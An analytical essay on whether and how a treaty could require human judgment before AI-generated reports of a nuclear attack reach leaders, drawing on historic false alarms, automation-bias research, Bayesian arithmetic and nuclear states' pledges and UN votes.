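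A strict enough setting can also make a filter close to a classifier of everything it lets through. According to Reim, the US infrared satellites produced about 1,200 false tracks for each real launch, so an unfiltered track has less than one chance in a thousand of being a missile. Removing 80 percent of the false tracks raises this to about one in 240. If the same software removed 99.99 percent of them and still kept every real launch, only 0.12 false tracks would remain for each real one, and about nine in ten tracks on the screen would be missiles (1 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.89). An officer would then have good reason to treat anything displayed as a missile, even though the program would still be called a filter.

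Combining data also involves judgments. A program that matched satellite reports with radar tracks too readily could make a large attack look like a small one.

A ban can still reserve for people the final judgment that an attack is under way. But defining the permitted filter by its purpose won't work, because its threshold can change while its purpose stays the same. A more practical rule would require that a person be able to reverse what the software did. Software would be allowed to rank, group or hide tracks but not delete them, and the crew would be able to restore any hidden track.

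### Six test cases

A clause that restricts only reports of an attack would still allow a filter to silently discard the track of a real launch, because a discarded track produces no report. A drafter could require the system to store discarded tracks and automatically return one to the crew if a different type of sensor detects something in the same place.

Random checks would help less. Suppose the satellites record 500 launches a year. At the rates above, the filter would discard about 480,000 false tracks, or some 1,300 a day, and a crew that reviewed a random 1 percent would look at about 13 a day. If the filter also discarded ten real launches that year, the crew would have a less than 10 percent chance of reviewing even one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Comparing the discards with launches that other sensors or governments had reported would find such errors far more often.

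If a machine gives a threat assessment with 97 percent confidence and an officer approves it in ten seconds, whether the clause permits this depends on what the officer saw. Ten seconds could be enough to properly dismiss an alert if the officer recognized an announced test. But an officer who saw only the confidence score has reviewed none of the evidence behind it, and a government could still claim compliance.

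Amoroso and colleagues discuss a similar practice in conventional war. They cite press reports, based on unnamed Israeli sources, that personnel spent about 20 seconds on each bombing target that an AI system had marked in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. They call such approval "a procedural façade of control." The pressure to decide quickly in Gaza reportedly came from superiors who wanted more targets, whereas in nuclear warning it comes from the missile's flight time, which managers cannot extend.

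The score may also greatly overstate the chance of an attack. Suppose developers tested the system on simulated events, half of which were attacks, and 97 percent of the events with this score were attacks. Outside the simulation, alerts are almost never attacks. If the true proportion were one in 100,000, an alert with the same score would have only about a 0.03 percent chance of being an attack (97/3 ÷ 100,000). In a severe crisis the proportion might be much higher, and estimating it is part of the officer's job.

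A ban would work better if it required the officer to examine the sensor data and record a view before seeing the machine's score. A minimum review time would be easy to write down, but the officer could spend it looking only at the score.

**Two AI systems confirm each other.** The second sentence of the clause forbids this, because no person has made a judgment. A rule that only banned a "sole classifier" might allow it. Agreement between two systems is also weaker evidence than it seems if they share training data or a supplier. If each system falsely reports an attack once in a thousand events, and a tenth of each system's errors come from a shared cause, both will falsely report an attack about once in 10,000 events, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent. A ban can exclude this case by stating that agreement between automated systems never counts as a human judgment,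 however different the systems are.

A state could have a person confirm the attack but let the machine alone count the missiles. The clause appears to forbid this because it mentions size, but its last words leave a loophole. An officer who has judged only the evidence that an attack exists has, in a sense, "judged the evidence," and the state could then attach any number to the report. The drafter should require a separate human judgment for each finding.

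An officer can't make that judgment by redoing the count. Saltini and colleagues describe a US missile defense radar, the AN/TPY-2, that uses algorithms to tell a warhead from other objects, and no officer could repeat that work for several hundred tracks. But an officer could compare the satellites' count of rocket plumes with the radars' count of objects. If the satellites detected five plumes and the radars detected thirty objects, the difference may be debris, decoys or multiple warheads, and the leader should learn that the count is in doubt.

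The clause permits a missile defense system to fire on its own classification as long as no report goes to a nuclear decision-maker. The Geneva draft similarly leaves room to exclude some types of systems. But leaders will soon learn that interceptors have been fired and may take this as confirmation of an attack, in which case the machine's classification would have reached the president indirectly.

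Exempting particular equipment would be risky because most parts of the US nuclear command network also serve conventional missions. The AN/TPY-2 radar, for example, has one mode for detecting missiles as they rise and another for guiding interceptors. Drafters should instead exempt the act of firing an interceptor, and add that neither the firing nor the classification that prompted it counts as evidence of a nuclear attack until a person has assessed the sensor data.

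**Communications fail and no person is available.** If the warning center stops responding while satellite data still reaches the president's aircraft, the clause forbids the system to send a verdict there, even if the attack is real. Many governments would want an exception for emergencies, but it would apply when damaged sensors and broken links made the system least reliable. An enemy cutting a cable or a government leaving a shift unstaffed could also trigger the exception.

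A safer fix would let the system pass on sensor data without judging whether the data show an attack. A qualified officer traveling with the president could then make that judgment, and a second staffed center could take over from the first. If everyone qualified were dead or out of reach, the president would have to wait for other evidence, such as a confirmed nuclear explosion. A state that depends on launching before the warheads land might reject this requirement.

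### What the person would need

Most of these repairs depend on giving the reviewer something besides the machine's conclusion. The obvious remedy is access to raw data, though not in the literal sense, because nobody can read radar returns until software turns them into a picture. The drafter could define "raw data" as sensor data from before any program classified signals as missiles. A display of it might show the heat source, its brightness over time and the state of the sensor.

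The rule should require separate types of sensor and separate paths to the reviewer's screen, because a second sensor type offers better protection if its data does not pass through the same AI. A state with only one type of sensor could not comply. Radar also cannot detect a distant missile early in its flight, so the drafter would have to decide what the crew may report before radar picks it up.

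If a ban required a statement of reasons, the officer's would be more useful than the machine's, because an AI system's explanation may sound convincing without showing how the system reached its answer. The officer could fill in a short form stating which sensors detected the event, whether they were working and which harmless explanations remain. An officer who had looked only at a confidence score would have trouble completing it. Filling in the form takes time, though, and Amoroso and colleagues warn that checking an AI system's output may use up the minutes the system was supposed to save.

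A minimum staffing rule would stop a state from complying by having one exhausted officer monitor the whole world. The rule could require two qualified people on each shift, at separate sites, and limit how many events each handles at once. It would also need to define "qualified." Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism," which goes beyond knowing how to operate the equipment.

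Logs would record what the software displayed, which data the officer opened and when the officer reached a decision. They can't stop a mistaken warning in progress, but after an exercise or false alarm, a reviewer could use them to find out whether officers ever disagreed with the software's assessment. Logs are also the remedy most likely to reveal secrets, so a state would probably show them only to its own reviewers, which would do little to help other states verify compliance.

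### Three forms of rule

The model clause mainly bans an outcome, namely a leader receiving a report that no person has judged. A drafter could instead place a duty on a person or require a particular technical design.

| Form of rule | Example | When a breach would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an outcome | No unjudged report of an attack may reach a leader | When a warning goes up the chain | Misses launches that a filter discards |
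| Duty on a person | The watch officer must examine the evidence before confirming an attack | When investigators question the officer or read the log | The officer may lack the time or data to comply |
| Design requirement | The system cannot send a report until a person releases it | When reviewers test the equipment | A person can press the button without judging anything |

Banning an outcome lets each country keep its own procedures, which suits warning systems as different as those of the United States and Pakistan. But real warnings of a large attack are so rare that a state might break the ban for decades, with software ready to send a prohibited report at any time, and never send one.

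A personal duty makes someone answerable. The Geneva draft rests on the same idea, that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines." But a duty can be unfair if the officer has ten seconds and a screen showing one number. It may also encourage officers to agree with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, point out that an operator who overrides a system is blamed if the override goes wrong, whereas one who accepts its advice can blame the system. A duty to judge should therefore come with protection for officers who disagree with the machine in good faith.

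A state's own reviewers can test a design requirement in peacetime by feeding the system a simulated attack and checking whether it sends a report before anyone acts. But engineers may replace the system within a few years, which could make a rule about screens and buttons obsolete.

International drafts usually mix these forms. The Geneva text prohibits some uses of autonomous weapons, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control," and lists measures to secure it, such as understandable interfaces and steps against automation bias. The prohibitions are firm, but most of the measures are only things that states "should" do. The ICRC (2026), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting which objects other autonomous weapons may attack.

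A similar mixture would suit nuclear warning. The model clause might then become:

> A revised illustration of the wording reads: "No report that a nuclear attack is under way, or of its origin or size, may reach anyone who can order or recommend nuclear use, or change the readiness of nuclear forces, until a qualified person has examined sensor data on that event and recorded a separate judgment of each finding. Warning systems must keep the tracks that software discards and make them available to that person. If no qualified person is available, a system may pass on sensor data but no findings. These rules do not restrict the firing of interceptors, which is not evidence of an attack."

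The ban still excludes the people assigned to judge the evidence, and a definition would have to say so. This version handles all six cases better than the original, but it is more than twice as long and gives negotiators more to dispute. They could argue as much over "examined" or "separate" as over "judged."

### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners would use a shorter phrase, "meaningful human control." Russia rejected it in a submission to the UN on military AI, along with "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and several similar terms. It argued that these terms "have no general relation to law" and only politicize the discussion. Russia accepts human control as a principle but, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, treats the choice of its forms and methods as an internal matter for each sovereign state.

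The objection has some force, because a government that wanted to automate its warning center could call almost any arrangement meaningful, and its rivals would have no agreed text to cite against it. Article 36 (2016), a British disarmament group, replied to critics of the phrase that "meaningful" marks where states still have to define the control they want. Substitutes such as "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states defined them. This is a good reason to use the phrase as a topic for negotiation, but a weak reason to put it into a finished rule without a definition.

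Russia's claim that such terms have no relation to law is less convincing. Human Rights Watch (2016) pointed out that disarmament law prohibits several weapons that lack human control, and that other bodies of law use control to decide who is liable for harm or who must prevent it. Russia also relies on the law of war, including the principle of proportionality, which has no numerical definition either. In a single document, it lists "increased reliability" among its own methods of control and rejects "reliability" as a concept for international discussion.

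Disagreement about terms extends well beyond Russia. Su and colleagues found in their SIPRI report that states lack shared definitions of human control and of a human in or on the loop, and have not specified which actions that inform a nuclear decision must stay in human hands. Even the term "NC3" refers mainly to command-and-control software in China, whereas the US definition covers a much wider set of infrastructure. A ban on "NC3 systems" might therefore include American satellites and leave out Chinese ones.

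"Human in the loop" creates a different problem because it comes from rules about weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces it to a 2012 US Defense Department definition, under which a person must select specific targets and authorize attacks on them. A warning system doesn't attack anything, so the definition doesn't cover who should judge the system's data.

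Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons have worried in private that promising human control over nuclear use could make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. This concern helped keep such a promise out of the 2023 US-led declaration on military AI. A drafter could address it by stating that nothing in the rule makes nuclear use lawful.

The revised clause describes what a person must do instead of using the word "meaningful", so it better addresses Russia's complaint about undefined terms. But it conflicts with other Russian positions. Russia does not want military AI systems to be defined by their functions alone, and the clause depends on what a system reports. Russia also opposes singling out existing highly automated systems for restrictions. It rejects "traceability" and "explainability", so it could object to requirements for logs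 and statements of reasons. Russia should find the permission for filtering easier to accept, since it lists using AI to gather and process information among its ways of reducing risk. The Russian papers concern military AI in general, so Russia's view of a rule limited to nuclear warning could differ.

States have been slow to settle such language in the Geneva talks. In one round of edits, the chair replaced "user" with "operator" and restored "identify" alongside "select and engage," according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By September 2026, "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment." Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a UN transcript. Turkey said for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant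 direct control, according to another UN transcript.

Precise wording doesn't guarantee agreement. The United States and Russia removed a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI from the Geneva text, according to a Washington Post report summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). That requirement was much more specific than "meaningful human control," and it closely resembles a duty to review a machine's report of an attack. In November, Russia objected even to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions," according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

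## Whether a human check reduces false alarms and missed attacks

The case for requiring a person to judge sensor data depends on that person catching mistakes a machine would pass on. The best-known evidence comes from four false alarms, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. Each time, a warning system wrongly indicated an attack, and no one retaliated.

### Four false alarms

On the morning of November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command center in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in a memo, reproduced in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that NORAD staff could not tell at first that the attack was fictitious. But the command posts also received satellite and radar data by direct lines, and the sensors were working normally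 and had detected nothing. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the contradiction within a minute. According to Brown, a threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes, while an Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off or were about to. The plane from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that crews in the Minuteman silos received a preliminary warning.

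The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live displays. It calls news reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

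Brown's account weakens Lin's argument that an AI system with all the sensor data would have treated the simulation as real. The simulated data entered NORAD's computer but not the direct sensor feeds. A program connected to both could have found the same contradiction the officers found, although a program that received only NORAD's output could not have.

In June 1980, a faulty chip caused false alarms by corrupting a message that NORAD sent constantly to the other command posts to test the lines. The message had zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip, worth less than 50 cents, turned some of them into twos. At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Over the next 15 minutes or so, displays there and at the Pentagon showed 2,020 land-based missiles, then another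 200 from submarines, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's staff never saw the false figures. Their display received its data by another route, as *False Missile Alert* (Secretary of Defense, 1980) explains, and they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

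The response continued even after the error was recognized. Within about two minutes, Strategic Air Command told its bomber crews to start their engines. About 24 minutes in, the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command sent up its airborne command post. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time missiles fired from Soviet territory would have landed. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the officer called the conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, finds this explanation far too generous. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command kept that alert going for 13 minutes after the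 other command posts ended their conference.

Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, told a famous story that probably also dates from June 3. He wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but that alarm came during the working day, and the hour and missile counts fit June 1980 better.

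Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet satellite-warning bunker when the system reported five missiles launched from the United States. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes this as a period of high political tension. The system had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had been told to expect a massive strike, and he reasoned that no one starts a war with five missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) points out that he also knew the system was new and relatively untested.

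The computer had probably sent the alarm up the chain automatically, so Petrov's role was to call his superiors and tell them it was false, not to withhold it as popular accounts say. Several more command centers would have reviewed the alarm, and Podvig told Russia Matters that the standard Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on home territory before launching. Petrov may not have prevented a war, but he did overrule the computer by using knowledge that was not built into it. His reasoning would have helped much less if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launch detections, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have fired by mistake.

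The radars that raised the alarm on January 25, 1995, had detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, show that it closely resembled a Trident missile from a US submarine. Its burned-out third stage trailed it at about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage would, and its nosecone came off at a similar height and speed. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded Russian radars.

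Norway had announced the launch in a letter a month earlier, but the letter never reached the radar crews. According to David Hoffman's account in the Washington Post, which Roberts (1998) placed in the Congressional Record as part of *NATO Expansion*, the operators feared a reprimand if they sent a panicky report and disaster if they kept quiet. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert up because he preferred that to taking the blame for a disaster. Blair (1997) writes that senior officers determined after about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response, that the rocket was heading far out to sea. Forden and colleagues think satellites watching the American missile fields had also reassured the officers.

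Historians still dispute how dangerous this was. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, and a former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and rates the incident's danger at three out of ten.

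### How much these cases prove

In three of the four alarms, Forden credits satellites that showed no launches. A second source of data therefore deserves much of the credit usually given to people. A program could compare two sources in well under a second, and as part of its remedy after June 1980, NORAD added software that checked outgoing messages against the data they were based on.

People had an advantage when the failure was new. After June 3, NORAD installed a program to recognize the error if it recurred. It did recur on June 6, and the program failed to stop it, but officers again saw from the sensor data that the attack was not real. Petrov's case also supports human judgment, since the error came from his satellites and he had no second sensor to consult.

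Hart and Goldwater's figures show how routine the work of dismissing false indications was. They cover 1979 and the first half of 1980.

| Type of event | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Missile display conferences, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 |

That is about seven display conferences a day, of which fewer than 4 percent concerned a possible threat. The four threat assessments came from the two computer failures, an old rocket body in a low orbit and a real Soviet missile exercise. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on June 6, which Podvig considers a mistake.

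Officers correctly dismissed every one of these events, which is good evidence that people can stop false alarms. But the figures are no evidence that people would recognize a real attack. No attack took place, so a crew that dismissed every alarm without looking would have the same record.

The surviving cases are also a selected sample. If a review had failed and started a nuclear war, the records might not have survived. The mildest cases are missing too. NORAD estimated that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but no one kept records of this before June 1980. Most of the remaining evidence comes from officials with reason to present the outcome favorably. Brown, for example, told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall.

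Luck may have helped officers dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They had no particular reason to expect an attack on those days, which made the warnings easier to disbelieve. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

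### When the crew gets it wrong

Conventional air defense is a harsher test of human checks because its crews do fire. Messmer notes that US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq even though human operators were in the loop. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms, and poor communications cut them off from units with a wider view of the airspace. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had tracked as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

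The Patriot crews could have refused to fire, so the procedure met the usual definition of a human in the loop. Unlike the officers at NORAD, they had no second source of data they could consult in time. They also believed the supposed missile was coming at them, so waiting seemed likely to get them killed.

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 is a harder case for supporters of a ban. On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had identified it as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The Navy's investigators concluded that the equipment had worked and that crew members under stress had unconsciously fitted the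 data to the attack they expected.

An automated rule based on the recorded altitude and transponder code would probably have counted against firing. The error came from human judgment, and requiring another officer to confirm the report would have helped only if that officer had checked the altitude data independently.

The crews' expectations probably matter more than any other difference between these cases. The crew of the Vincennes was already in a battle, while NORAD's crews dismissed false indications every day and saw the number 200 appear on a quiet night. Warning officers in a nuclear crisis would be closer to the Vincennes crew's position, because recent intelligence would lead them to expect missiles. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that people decide badly under stress and time pressure, and that leaders tend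 to fixate on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the early days, and officials had time to reject them, whereas warning officers would have only minutes.

### Experiments on automation bias

Amoroso and colleagues explain automation bias partly through Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slower analysis. Under a tight deadline, people tend to accept their intuitive answer. They give most weight to the information in front of them, such as a machine's assessment, and neglect information they would have to look for. The machine's assessment also serves as an anchor, so people adjust their later estimates too little from it. These mechanisms are plausible, but Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how strongly they would affect a warning crew.

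Laboratory studies give some idea of how much people over-rely on automated aids. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event about 40 percent of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events about 3 percent of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

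People can become worse at catching an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave participants several flight tasks at once and automated one of them. Participants caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

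Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military warning in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed them advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among people who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore lead an officer to trust it too much, and a reviewer who distrusts machines may reject a true warning.

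None of these participants was a trained warning officer, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The experiments also included many errors in a short session, whereas a good classifier might give a false report of attack once in an officer's career. Parasuraman's result suggests that such an officer would be slow to suspect it. But it is hard to approve a report of nuclear war out of habit. In 1979, officers began to doubt the report they received within a minute, which is better than most of the students did. Podvig is less reassured by the 1980 incident. He points out that crews took random numbers seriously while the sensor data in front of them showed no attack, and he expects a polished assessment from an AI system to be harder to dismiss.

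### The arithmetic of a second opinion

How much a human check reduces false alarms depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches. In a hypothetical example, a machine judges 1,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, so it produces an average of one false report every ten years. A reviewer who catches 90% of these errors would reduce that to one every 100 years, but catching 10% would reduce it only to one about every 11 years.

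The value of a human check depends on how often the reviewer catches the machine's errors. An officer who judges 99 percent of all events correctly may still catch few of those errors, because the events the machine gets wrong may also mislead people, or because the officer sees only the machine's output. The laboratory catch rates, from about one-third to four-fifths, fall between those of the two reviewers in the example.

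Reviewers can also reject a true warning. Suppose the machine detects 99 percent of real attacks and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 5 percent of its correct reports. Leaders would then receive no warning of about 6 percent of attacks, up from 1 percent without the check (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.06). The check also cannot catch attacks that the machine never reported. To reduce missed attacks, a state would have to let an officer who watches the sensors raise the alarm without the machine, which would produce more false alarms.

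Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely an attack is. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a reported attack is real:

chance that the report is true = true reports ÷ (true reports + false reports)

If the chance of an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, the machine would produce on average 0.00099 true reports and 0.1 false ones a year. About 99 percent of its reports of attack would be false, even though it is wrong about only one harmless event in 10,000, because harmless events are so much more common than attacks.

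The same calculation gives a very different result in a severe crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack in a single week is one in 100 and the machine's error rates stay the same.

| Arrangement | False reports reaching leaders in normal years | Attacks that produce a warning | Chance that a report is true, quiet year | Chance that a report is true, crisis week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | One in 10 years | 99% | 1% | 84% |
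| With a reviewer who catches one error in ten | One in 11 years | 94% | 1% | 84% |
| With a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten | One in 100 years | 94% | 9% | 98% |

In the quiet year, the better reviewer stops about 1,800 false reports for every true one wrongly dismissed. In the crisis week, it stops between three and four. A government that considered a missed attack ten times as bad as a false report would want the review in the quiet year but might drop it in the crisis. Exercises, dispersing forces and enemy deception could also make the machine less accurate in a crisis, when its reports are more believable.

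Petrov's reasoning was an informal version of Bayes' rule. He thought an attack with five missiles very unlikely and a fault in a new system fairly likely, so he concluded that the alarm was probably false. The same reasoning would lead an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with a single warhead meant to blind the radars.

Even with the better reviewer, a confirmed report in the quiet year is false about nine times in ten. Data from an independent sensor can make confirmed reports more reliable. Suppose a radar detects 99 percent of real attacks and also shows an attack for only one in 1,000 of the false reports that the reviewer confirms. If the radar shows an attack, the chance that the confirmed report is true rises from 9 percent to about 99 percent.

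### When a check helps

The radar has this effect only if its errors are independent of the machine's and the reviewer sees its data separately. Officers in 1979 and 1980 could compare the raw sensor indications with NORAD's processed result, and after June 1980 Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to do so under most conditions before alerting the bombers. A rule that kept the sensor feeds separate would preserve that comparison.

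Officers also need time to use the data. The false alarms of 1979 and 1995 took about six to eight minutes to resolve. That would fit within the flight of a land-based missile but take up most of the ten minutes left after a submarine launch. A requirement for human review is therefore more useful to a state that can wait than to one that plans to fire before a short-range attack lands. Amoroso and colleagues add that officers can't tell from a machine's high average accuracy whether today's report is one of its rare mistakes, so they can't safely skip the review.

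Exercises in which the AI is sometimes wrong would probably work best if the errors came at irregular intervals, since Parasuraman's participants caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. The exercises would also need true reports, or crews would learn to dismiss every alarm. Brown similarly told Carter in 1980 that repeated false alarms must not cause a real one to be ignored.

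Training on procedures alone may not be enough. Hart and Goldwater doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every possible scenario, and asked whether controllers learned to balance checklists with judgment. Podvig thinks officers followed the checklist too readily in June 1980. He suggests it might have helped if the checklist had included an option for an officer who doesn't trust the system and doesn't know why it is behaving that way.

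Few officers would choose that option if they expected punishment for it. According to Messmer, Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol. The Russian radar crews of 1995 avoided making a judgment partly because they expected blame if they were wrong. A reviewer who can escape blame only by passing the alarm upward will catch few errors, regardless of the data.

It also matters who the reviewer works for. Strategic Air Command, which had bombers to protect, reacted to the displays within two minutes, while NORAD, which had none, reported that its sensors had detected nothing. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who would respond. By the same reasoning, an officer who checks a classifier should not answer to the commander whose missiles would be lost if the warning came too late.

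## Which nuclear-armed states might accept a ban

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each decides for itself who checks its missile warnings. Seven have publicly promised some form of human control over those weapons, according to official statements collected by the Arms Control Association. None of the seven has explicitly promised that a person will judge whether an attack is under way, but some have come close, and the wording of their pledges suggests which governments would have to concede the least to accept a ban.

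### What the pledges cover

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. Few things inform such a decision more directly than a report of incoming missiles, so the three governments have arguably already promised to keep people in threat characterization. But an officer who forwards a software assessment without examining it is also involved. The governments also decide for themselves which actions are critical, so one of them could claim that the critical action is a general's briefing to the president and automate everything before it.

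The Trump administration restated the American pledge in May 2026, in its report to a review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but it left out the words "all actions critical to." Without those words, which required a person at every critical step, a single person somewhere between the sensors and the president might be enough. "In all cases" is stricter in another respect, because it leaves no exception for when communications fail.

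Congress has adopted a narrower rule in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." Execution begins after the president has decided, so this wording does not cover warning. The promise about informing the president therefore rests on statements by the executive branch, which a later administration could drop without asking Congress. Adding attack assessment to section 1638 would make the promise harder to abandon.

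Pakistan has also accepted the broad formula. Like the United States, Britain and France, it endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the 2022 language on informing and executing decisions. In its own submission to the UN, Pakistan supported a narrower formula, "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China's pledges cover the least of the warning process. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." In a white paper a year later, China called for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to stay under human control. That wording leaves room for fully automated threat characterization, because a radar is not a weapons system and a leader can take responsibility for a decision after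 relying entirely on a machine's report.

Russia's wording is harder to classify. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia promised to give human judgment "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons matters, according to an unofficial machine translation. Those matters presumably include warning, but a president who orders a launch also plays a decisive role, even if all the information behind the order came from software.

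| State | Wording | Does it cover threat characterization? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Probably |
| Britain and France | Human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Probably |
| Pakistan | The same formula, through the 2024 blueprint | Probably |
| Russia | Human judgment has "a decisive role" (2026) | Possibly |
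| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" stay under human control (2026) | Probably not |
| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | No |
| Israel and North Korea | No known pledge | No |

### The UN vote of December 2025

None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported a broader principle when it came to a vote at the United Nations. The General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, concerns AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It demands that "human control and oversight" of those systems continue until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to declare that the systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons."

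The resolution is not legally binding and does not explicitly mention early warning, though its preamble comes closer by raising concerns about hallucinations, misleading outputs and "induced distortions in decision-making environments." A government could still claim to meet the resolution's demand by overseeing its warning system in general while letting software classify attacks on its own.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

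Mexico, which led the drafting, had already softened the text to gain the nuclear powers' support. Egypt's delegate regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that those states had still refused to support it, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

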